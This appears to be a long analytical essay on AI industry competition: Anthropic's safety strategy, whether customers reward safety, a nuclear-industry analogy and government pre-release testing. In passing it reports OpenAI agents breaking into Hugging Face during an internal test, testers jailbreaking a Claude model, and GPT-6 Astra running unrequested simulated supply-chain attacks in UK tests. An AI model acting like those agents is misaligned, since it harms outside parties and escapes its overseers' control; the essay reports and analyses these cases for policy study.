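Which company builds a current model seems to affect its safety somewhat. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique by a pseudonymous author, accepts that Anthropic's models show fewer everyday alignment failures than OpenAI's, meaning that they less often depart from what their developers intend. But Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has also had incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe ones.

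### In the lead or close behind

Soon after the Accord, Anthropic said in a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this in a list of criticisms of the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and Amodei's answer. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the listed episodes better, including this one, but repeated that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" if the company running it is at the frontier.

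The parts of the third premise don't all require a company to hold the same position in the race. Safety researchers need models with the abilities they want to study, and a company a few months behind the leader has models almost as capable as the leader's. By this reasoning, Anthropic needs to stay in the leading group but doesn't need to be first.

A stronger position may help more with governments, and CA23 agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for policy influence. But Anthropic's influence has had limits. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. In February 2026, when it was already a leading developer, Anthropic (2026) wrote that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction with the federal government. The Accord followed seven months later, but by then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the change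 is hard to credit to Anthropic's example.

Setting norms raises the question of whose interests they serve. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but that his commercial ambitions come first. Karpf argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf also expects outside monitoring to fail unless a government enforces it.

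Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies shouldn't be trusted as a complete solution, and he asks for legislation. This answers the charge that he wants the industry to police itself, but it doesn't show whether he would support rules that put Anthropic at a disadvantage. A successful race to the top would produce a law that makes rivals adopt Anthropic's practices, but a leading company that cared only about its market position might ask for the same law.

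### Which practices rivals have copied

The best-documented case is the safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, report that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them by law. Some of Anthropic's critics credit it with influencing other companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic got OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks, and CA23 thinks it has probably improved some of its competitors' practices.

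Anthropic's example was only one influence, however. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR itself with introducing the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Governments also pressed for them. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write one. Anthropic more plausibly influenced OpenAI, which published its framework only three months after Anthropic's, than the companies that waited until after Seoul.

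System cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks, have spread between developers. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic now publishes them too. Developers haven't always published these documents at release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its equivalent document about three weeks later.

A newer practice may be spreading in the same way. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund found in March that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. By December Mowshowitz had read risk reports from OpenAI and occasionally Google. But SB 53 requires companies to report similar information, so OpenAI and Google may be following the law as much as Anthropic's example. OpenAI's quickest response came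 in September, when Altman promised to match Amodei's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported.

Filters that block help with biological weapons have had a more mixed effect on competitors. Anthropic says some other companies have added filters similar to its own. But its filters also block a good deal of legitimate biology work, and Amodei complains that competitors advertise their more permissive models to the scientists affected.

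Fewer companies have adopted other restrictions. Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier developer to refuse to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating through third countries, and that as far as he knows it is still the only one. In July 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in favour of permissive rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic refused to sign, citing safety. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, suggests that the company wanted to protect its control of the technology.

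Rivals have copied documents and promises more readily than restrictions that reduce sales. This fits the condition that Askell and colleagues call low exposure, because a company loses little by publishing a document even if its rivals don't. This evidence comes from only a few cases, though, and several are from Amodei's own account.

A leader can also make it easier for others to lower their standards. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, another GovAI analysis, found that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, take rivals' models into account when they judge the risk of their own. A company that does this might relax a safeguard because a competitor has a weaker one.

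### Weighing the benefits against a faster race

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety standards, and that it draws its rivals into both races. This is worthwhile only if the standards at "the top" are high enough, and he considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can still raise standards from second place.

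In his answer to Calvin in October 2026, Amodei defended the strategy by listing the sacrifices Anthropic had made for it. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners could use them, to improve their defences. He estimated that Anthropic gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. He also cited the company's support for SB 53, its strict biological filters and its public stance during its February clash with the Defense Department.

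Calvin's list includes a team to design Anthropic's own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei says these are ordinary business from before his call for pacing. But a company speeds up the field through its ordinary business, so these items should be weighed against any safety benefits of its lead.

Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but it shows what Anthropic gave up rather than how much danger this removed. To compare that benefit with the harm of a faster race, someone would have to estimate how quickly OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic didn't exist, and whether they would have been less careful. Without such an estimate, Amodei's claim that the track record "validates the overall strategy" goes further than the evidence. The strategy also seems not to have been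 enough by itself, since Amodei wrote his September essay to argue that the whole industry must slow down.

### The argument from authoritarian rivals

Amodei also opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This argument concerns democratic countries' lead over China, not Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Any American developer could keep the United States ahead, even one less careful than Anthropic.

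In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in 2025 that the United States should restrict sales of advanced chips to China. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that this didn't conflict with his fear of a race, because the race he feared was one in which the two countries were equally matched. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports his view, since the smaller a leader's advantage is, the fewer precautions it can take without falling behind.

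The American lead over China is much larger in computing power than in the quality of models. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described a substantial lead in computing power, citing an estimate that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The lead in model quality averages seven months in Epoch AI's data. Anthropic attributes this smaller gap partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese companies' use of American computing power through data centres abroad.

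By a simple calculation, American developers who use up such a lead by slowing down gain extra time for safety work equal to the lead, however much they slow down. Suppose they are L months ahead and slow down to a fraction r of their previous speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. China catches up after L/(1 − r) months. With a lead of seven months and half the previous speed, this takes 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven extra months for safety work. The gain is also seven months if they stop completely, in which case China catches up after seven months, or if they continue at 90 per cent of their previous speed, in which case it takes 70 months.

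The extra time therefore can't exceed the lead unless China slows down too. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels, which is longer than a seven-month lead allows, so he combines pacing with export controls and talks with China. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly. Mowshowitz thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to restrain China, so he doesn't consider the danger of losing the lead a strong objection to a pause.

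Some critics reject the argument's view of China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* includes the objection that authoritarian rule at home doesn't make a government a threat to other countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, after 2021 and 2022, general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became concern about China in particular, without a clear account of what China would gain by reaching AGI first. If these critics are right, a small lead, or none, might be enough. But a supporter of Amodei's view can reply that a state could cause a disaster without attacking anyone, since an AI system that escaped its control could harm people everywhere. That reply no longer depends on the type of government, so it gives democracies a reason to make any developer safer, Chinese or American.

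The same calculation applies between companies. CA23 believes that Anthropic, whatever Amodei says, plans to reach the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic could slow down alone for less than a month before a rival caught up. To gain more time, it would need its rivals to slow down too, which is the second step in Amodei's September plan.

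## Whether customers reward safety

The race to the top, as Amodei describes it, relies more on recruits than on customers. Other executives put far more weight on customers. If customers pay for safety, a developer can be careful without falling behind, and Alder no longer has a reason to go fast. The argument runs:

1. Customers want AI systems they can trust.
2. They can tell safer developers from less safe ones.
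3. They will pay the safer developer more, or switch to it.
4. Safety is therefore profitable, and so is any cooperation with governments that proves it.

Customers who want safety won't reward it if they can't recognise it, or if they find a rival's model cheaper or better at the job. The conclusion therefore depends on all of the first three premises.

### What executives claim

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said at Stanford in spring 2026 that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and in the transcript published by McDowell (2026) she points out that no business wants Claude to make things up more often or produce harmful answers.

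In Google DeepMind's *The future of intelligence*, a podcast from late 2025, Hassabis describes "good commercial pressure to be responsible". He argues that a company renting an AI agent will want to know what limits the agent has, so "cowboy operations won't get the business". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an audience in London that "if you don't trust it, you're not going to use it", a line TechRadar used as the title of its report. In August 2026, a few weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter explaining why it had slowed some of its training. The newsletter calls models that people can trust "essential to delivering better products".

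Nadella and OpenAI are talking about trust, which is a customer's belief that a developer does what customers rely on it to do. Trustworthiness is whether the developer actually does it. Customers can reward a developer only for what they believe about it. A developer can earn their trust with careful engineering, but also with a familiar brand or good advertising. A careful developer that talks openly about its failures may earn less trust than a careless one that keeps quiet. The argument works only if trust follows trustworthiness fairly closely, which is the second premise.

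### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

"Safety" covers two kinds of protection. Buyer safety protects the customer from problems such as false answers, leaked data or an agent that deletes the wrong files. Other measures protect outsiders from external harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design, or damage by a system that has escaped its developer's control.

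Executives who explain why safety sells mostly give examples of safety that protects the buyer. Irina Ghose, who runs Anthropic's business in India, said in April 2026 that "trust trumps everything else" for customers. According to Business Standard's *Responsibility, trust critical for AI systems*, she listed three principles behind safety: honesty, extended thinking (letting a model reason for longer before it answers), and keeping customers' data secure and out of training. These principles benefit the buyer but have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

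| Measure | Whom it mainly protects | Whether a buyer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers | The buyer | Yes, by using the model |
| Keeping customer data out of training | The buyer | Partly, through contracts and audits |
| Resistance to users who try to get round the safeguards | Both | Partly, by trying to get round them |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Outsiders | Hardly, since few buyers could test it properly |
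| Containing agents during the developer's own tests | Outsiders | No, because the tests take place inside the company |

The third row is the best support for the executives' claim. Safeguards that stop a user from extracting weapon instructions can also stop a user from extracting a company's secrets. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune profile of the company, reports that many business customers consider Claude harder to push past its limits in both cases. The safeguards these customers pay for also give outsiders some protection for free. Customers' and outsiders' interests also overlap on loss of control, since a business that gives an agent access to its own network doesn't want the agent to break out of it.

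But the two kinds of safety sometimes conflict. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, also hinder legitimate researchers. Some business customers insist on Zero Data Retention, meaning the developer doesn't store what they type. This protects their secrets but makes it harder to notice a user who is slowly assembling an attack over many conversations. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system meant to reconcile privacy with abuse detection. Its software would look for patterns of serious abuse in data that stays under the customer's control, then delete the data and keep only a narrow record of any abuse it found. If the system works, it will reduce the conflict, but OpenAI had to pay engineers to solve a problem that its customers' demands had created.

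Daniela Amodei said that safety and revenue were "100% in alignment" until recently. The tension appeared when Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models. Customers wanted them, and she found it "uncomfortable" to refuse. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this even harder to bear. Hassabis also sounded less confident in 2026 than he had on the podcast. In another Stanford transcript from McDowell (2026), he said that AI companies are in a "prisoners' dilemma", the game that Alder and Birch played.

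Hassabis's two statements are compatible if they concern different kinds of safety. A business that rents an agent will ask about its guardrails, because the agent could damage the business. It is much less likely to ask whether the developer spent three extra months checking that the model couldn't help a stranger attack someone else.

### Why buyers can't see what they would be paying for

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) what happens when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't. His example is used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and half are bad ones, called lemons. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a lemon, but they can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, $7,000. The owner of a good car, who wants at least $8,000, keeps it. Now only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000.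 A buyer and an owner who could have agreed on $9,000 for a good car never make the deal.

If buyers can't tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, they will pay both the same price, and the careful one will earn less because its costs are higher. Since developers choose the quality of what they sell, the careful one can stay in the market by cutting precautions that buyers can't see.

Used-car dealers can get around this problem by offering a warranty or building a reputation, because the buyer of a lemon finds out within months and tells other people. This also works for buyer safety in AI. A bank will notice if its chatbot invents interest rates, and it can switch to another supplier.

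Customers don't reward AI companies for preventing harm to outsiders. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni described qualities that buyers can't judge even after the purchase, and economists now call products with such qualities credence goods. After a surgeon removes a patient's appendix, for instance, the patient feels the same whether or not the appendix was diseased. Similarly, a business's copy of an AI model works equally well whether or not the developer has strong defences against terrorists.

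Serious incidents are also too rare for buyers to learn much from a clean record. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident each year and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. The careless developer has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without an incident, compared with 90 per cent for the careful one. A buyer who watched both for a decade would usually see no difference. Real buyers have much less time, since the leading model changes every few weeks.

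Even after an incident, customers depend on what the developer tells them. Three days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, executives at other AI companies were still asking for basic details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The reports came out about a month later. If people who build AI couldn't tell what had gone wrong, a customer with less expertise, such as a hospital choosing a chatbot, was unlikely to be able to.

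Someone else can inspect a product for the buyer, which is one reason companies value government tests. But someone has to arrange the inspections, and a label is of little use unless every seller has to meet the same standard. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes a market that rewards companies for exceeding a safety standard, but only alongside a supervised process for writing the standard and ongoing compliance checks backed by penalties. On this view, public institutions help create customers' rewards for safety, so a company can't cite those rewards as a reason to do without the institutions.

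### A safety measure that doesn't pay

Even perfectly informed customers might reward safety too little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety measure costs a developer $1bn a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2 to 1 per cent. An incident would cost the developer $20bn in lost business and do $200bn of damage to outsiders. On average, the measure would save the developer $0.2bn a year, which is less than it costs, and would save outsiders $2bn a year.

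| | Cost of an incident | Yearly benefit of the measure | Benefit minus the $1bn cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $20bn | $0.2bn | −$0.8bn |
| Everyone together | $220bn | $2.2bn | +$1.2bn |

The measure is clearly worth taking for everyone together, but a developer that thinks only about its customers will turn it down. The customers in this example aren't indifferent, since they would punish an incident by taking away $20bn of business. The punishment is just too small compared with the damage. (If those customers moved to rivals, some of the $20bn would be a gain for someone else, and the total benefit would be closer to $2bn. The measure would still be worth taking.)

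The measure pays for itself only if 1 per cent of the developer's loss is more than $1bn, so the developer would have to lose more than $100bn of custom. That is more than two years of revenue for a company that takes in $40bn a year. A company might lose that much if an accident drove most of its customers away for good, so the trust argument is strongest when a single accident could ruin the developer. It is weaker when the developer would survive an accident that greatly harms outsiders. A court could then make the measure worth the cost to the developer by making it pay for more than $80bn of the damage to outsiders, if the company had the money.

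Customers could also reward the measure every year instead of waiting to punish an accident. The developer is $0.8bn short, so it would gain from the measure if customers who valued it added slightly more than that to yearly profit. For a company with $40bn in revenue, this is about 2 per cent of sales, so even a mild preference among buyers could pay for a good deal of safety. But buyers can only prefer a measure if they know about it and can compare it with what rivals do, so this argument also depends on the second premise.

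When Altman supported Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026, he wrote that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and monitoring "have significant costs", the Los Angeles Times reported. He thought the benefits of pacing as a whole were well worth those costs. That judgement doesn't depend on customers covering them, and he doesn't claim that every safety measure earns back what it costs.

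### What business buyers choose

Anthropic is the best test case, since it is the developer most closely associated with safety and sells mostly to businesses. Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* put the business share of Anthropic's revenue at 80 per cent in mid-2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic was a serious rival to OpenAI for business customers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, published survey data that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25 per cent and Google's at about 20 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures, saying it had more than a million business customers.

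Kahn reports that, according to figures the two companies gave investors, Anthropic had $3.1bn in revenue from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their products, and OpenAI had $2.9bn from its own API. A company known for caution could therefore compete with a much larger rival, which is also good evidence that safety work doesn't doom a developer commercially.

It is harder to show that Anthropic's customers came for the safety, though some did. Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that its own clients had pushed it towards a closer partnership with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. The pressure came especially from clients in finance and health care, where data leaks are expensive. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support the clients' view of Claude. All three premises seem to hold for these customers,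 at least for buyer safety.

But Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely because it does their tasks better, especially programming. The design company Figma chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because its code was consistently impressive, and kept using OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, though a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some of its office software after finding that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Neither company gave safety as a reason.

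Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers trust Claude to do what they ask, and the company's executives present this reliability as a product of its safety work. This is probably partly true, because research on making a model follow its developer's intentions also helps it follow a customer's instructions. Because of this overlap, Anthropic's sales don't measure demand for safety separately from demand for a good product. A rival could win customers back by matching Claude's reliability, without doing anything to stop its own model from helping people make biological weapons.

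Cheaper competitors also limit what customers will pay for safety. At the end of 2025, competing models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and Chinese companies were giving away strong programming models. Most businesses were still willing to pay more for slightly better accuracy, but Kahn suspects that they may stop if the models become more alike. A careful developer could then be charging customers extra for protection that mostly benefits other people.

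Procurement rules (the conditions a large buyer sets for its suppliers) could turn a vague preference for safety into a firm demand. The Zero Data Retention arrangements are one example, but they protect the buyer. Of the buyers discussed here, only the US Defense Department made the use of AI against other people a condition of business, and in its dispute with Anthropic it wanted fewer restrictions.

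### What the public wants and what it does

Surveys of the public cast doubt on Nadella's claim that people won't use what they don't trust. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that about two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. The gap may be even wider in the United States. In the conversation published by McDowell, Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, told Hassabis that surveys there show a very negative view of AI. OpenAI meanwhile counts more than a billion users.

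People may use a product they distrust because it is free, because their employer tells them to, or because they check its answers. They may also trust it to write an email but not to choose a medical treatment. So a low trust score in a survey doesn't mean lost sales, and it can't show which developer people would prefer if they had better information.

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask tens of thousands of Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, its report on the interviews, found that the people who described benefits were often the same people who described worries. This fits the pattern of people using AI despite distrusting it, but the study included only people who already used Claude, so it is a poor guide to whether fear keeps customers away.

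Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms in early 2026 was closer to a real test of whether customers reward safety. Claude rose to the top of the download charts in Apple's App Store in the days after the dispute became public. Axios took this as a sign that putting competition before safety may not win over consumers. Buyers are expected to ignore safety that protects other people, but many of those who downloaded Claude were presumably reacting to a stand that protected others as well as themselves.

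This is the strongest evidence in the executives' favour, although downloads are free and a week of popularity may not last. The circumstances were also unusual, because the refusal was on the front pages, it concerned weapons and surveillance, and anyone could compare the two companies after OpenAI made its own deal with the department. Most safety measures get no such publicity, and neither would $1bn of spending on better containment for a company's agents.

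### Customers' response to the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face should have been a good test of whether customers punish unsafe developers, because it was serious and well publicised, and the public knew which company was responsible. OpenAI's reported revenue still rose. The Business Times reported on 13 August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue run rate had passed $40bn a year. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70bn. A run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so these figures correspond to monthly revenue of about $3.3bn and $5.8bn.

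If both figures are right, the incident didn't cause a collapse in OpenAI's sales. That is evidence against the strongest form of the trust argument, that customers leave quickly and in large numbers after a failure. But the $70bn figure is unconfirmed, and OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters' questions about it. The two figures may also come from different sets of accounts, and "annual recurring revenue" usually leaves out one-off sales, which "revenue run rate" can include.

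Even a confirmed rise wouldn't show that customers ignored the incident, because nobody knows how much OpenAI would have earned without it. Demand for AI was growing fast, and on 3 September OpenAI began to release a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Many businesses sign contracts for a year or more, so an unhappy customer might not leave until 2027. Others may have stayed because they approved of OpenAI's response, which included slowing some of its training and inviting outside researchers to investigate. Those customers would have been rewarding safety, or at least the appearance of it.

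Customers also had little reason to feel wronged by the incident, because the agents attacked another company during an internal test. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, thought that the findings should make all companies rethink how they secure AI agents. A business that follows this advice will become safer by putting tighter controls on every agent it uses, including those from Anthropic and Google, but it will still be an OpenAI customer.

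To settle whether customers reward safety, someone would need to compare contract renewals at OpenAI and its rivals before and after July 2026, among customers with similar needs. The companies have these records but haven't published them.

### When one accident hurts every developer

So far customers have been choosing between developers, but an accident might turn them against AI in general. The companies would then share a reputation, and all of them would lose business when one had an accident.

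This changes the earlier example. Suppose there are six developers, and an incident at any one of them costs each of the six $20bn, or $120bn in total. A measure that removes one percentage point of risk at one developer is then worth $1.2bn a year to the six together, more than its $1bn cost. The developer taking the measure still gains only $0.2bn, so it would still turn the measure down if it had to pay alone. But its five rivals gain $1bn between them. If each rival contributed $0.18bn, the developer would pay only the remaining $0.1bn, and all six would come out ahead.

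A shared reputation therefore gives rivals a reason to help each other with safety, and even to pay for it. But if customers move from the company that had the accident to one that didn't, the rivals profit from the accident and have no commercial reason to prevent it. The argument from shared reputation assumes that customers don't tell developers apart, which is the opposite of what the trust argument assumes.

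Airlines have long treated safety as a reputation they share. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that airlines discovered that a company that raises a fear about its own product does worse than one that says nothing, because the word "safety" reminds people of danger. Gioino applies this to Amodei's habit of talking about the risks of AI. If the same is true of AI, a developer that publishes frank warnings could lose customers for itself and its rivals. The whole industry would then have a reason to keep quiet, even though outsiders need the information.

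The comparison with airlines also has a limit. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, said in the Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." As long as the public tolerates AI failures, an AI company has less to fear from a rival's accident than an airline does.

### What made the nuclear operators cooperate

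American nuclear power companies had more to fear. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One company ran the plant, but all the others faced public hostility and the prospect of much stricter regulation. Before the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the private inspection body that OpenAI cited in 2019 as a model for AI companies. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), comes from the operators' view that another bad accident at any plant could ruin them all.

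INPO sent teams of experienced engineers, some borrowed from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. It kept the grades from the public but showed them to the companies' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues whose businesses he was putting at risk. The operators also shared reports of equipment failures and near misses, so that a fault found at one plant could be fixed at the rest. Over the following decades, plants became more reliable and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO was not the only cause, because the government tightened its own rules at the same time.

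Operators faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurance company required its members to belong to INPO and considered their grades when setting premiums, so a poor inspection cost money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, could close a plant. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, INPO complained about poor management for years with little result. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees treats the regulator's power as an important part of INPO's success, because operators knew the commission could step in if they ignored their peers.

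Helping each other also posed little financial risk to the operators. Most were regional monopolies in 1979, and state regulators usually let them pass reasonable costs on to customers. A utility in Illinois lost no business by showing one in Georgia how to maintain a pump. INPO survived after some states opened their electricity markets to competition, so competition alone doesn't rule out such a body. But electricity is the same whoever sells it, and households don't choose a supplier for its reactor design.

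AI developers share some of these conditions. There are few of them, and the Hugging Face incident gave them an early warning that did much less damage than Three Mile Island. But they have no common insurer that charges a careless member more, and no federal agency in the United States can shut down a frontier model as the commission could shut down a reactor. Inspectors would also need to see the methods on which the companies compete. An engineer on loan from Google who examined how OpenAI trains and contains its models would learn a good deal that could help Google improve Gemini.

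## Testing by governments and outside evaluators

Government institutes and a few small nonprofits now test developers' AI models. They don't sell AI models themselves, so a developer has less to fear from them than from a rival's engineers. But they need the developer's consent to run tests, and the developer often decides what they see and how long they have, and sometimes what they can publish.

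### What happens in a government test

When a developer gives CAISI a model, government staff test how much it could help someone break into computers or make biological or chemical weapons. According to CAISI, experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

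In 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared it with its previous version and two OpenAI models to see what dangers it added to those already on the market. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the upgraded model completed 90 per cent of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biology research questions, but beat them on some when it could use specialist software. The testers also got past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. The two institutes published these findings in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

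Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to check how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made while booking. The harm in the Hugging Face break-in likewise came from what the agents did along the way.

### How long the testers have

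On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to powerful models. A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public usually gets a model after these partners, so the delay before public release can be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) points out. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the early access period applies only to models that the director of the National Security Agency designates after a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology might not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

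An early draft of Trump's AI order gave the government 90 days for testing. The companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026), and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, warned the president that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China. This is the clearest evidence that competition shortens testing. A company's lead typically lasts about seven weeks, so a 90-day wait could outlast it, and a 30-day wait would take up more than half of it.

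Altman said the final order "gets the balance right", and there are reasonable arguments for a short window. CAISI can keep testing after release, and a developer can hand over a nearly finished model. But a late change can make the test out of date. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early warning about this from the group that became METR. After testing GPT-4, the group said it would need to experiment on the final version before it could judge the model's dangers reliably.

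An AI company, Alder, loses much less by waiting for outside testing if its competitor, Birch, waits too. But testing before release is voluntary, so Birch can release its model while Alder's is still being tested. Companies will be more tempted to skip a longer testing period, which is a reason to agree first that the same minimum applies to everyone, and then debate how many days it should be.

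### Who sees the results and who can stop a release

The US government can't block a release under these arrangements. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the full text of the first two agreements, signed in 2024, was secret and that the announcement mentioned no consequence for ignoring a bad test result. The June order explicitly rules out using it to require a licence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, welcomed the order but said the government should be able to block systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security.

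The public now learns less from American tests than it did in 2024. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into practice, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that it still wasn't publishing them in November. By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head. Its budget was $10m a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Supporters think this change may bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that political staff will tone down findings the industry dislikes.

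Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people then install. The test measured the underlying model rather than the filtered product that customers use. The results came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the first customers chose the model before they could see the results.

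METR was quicker with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, publishing a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation on 22 September, the day the model went on sale. There is no public sign that either test delayed a release. The testers may have prompted smaller changes, since CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements, but outsiders cannot confirm this without the companies' records. Anthropic did delay releasing its Mythos-class models, but Amodei attributed the delay to the company's own work on safeguards.

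A government without a veto over testing can still use other powers. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Bloomberg doesn't link this decision to a test result, but a developer that shows officials a dangerous model has to consider how they might use what they learn.

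### What each side gains

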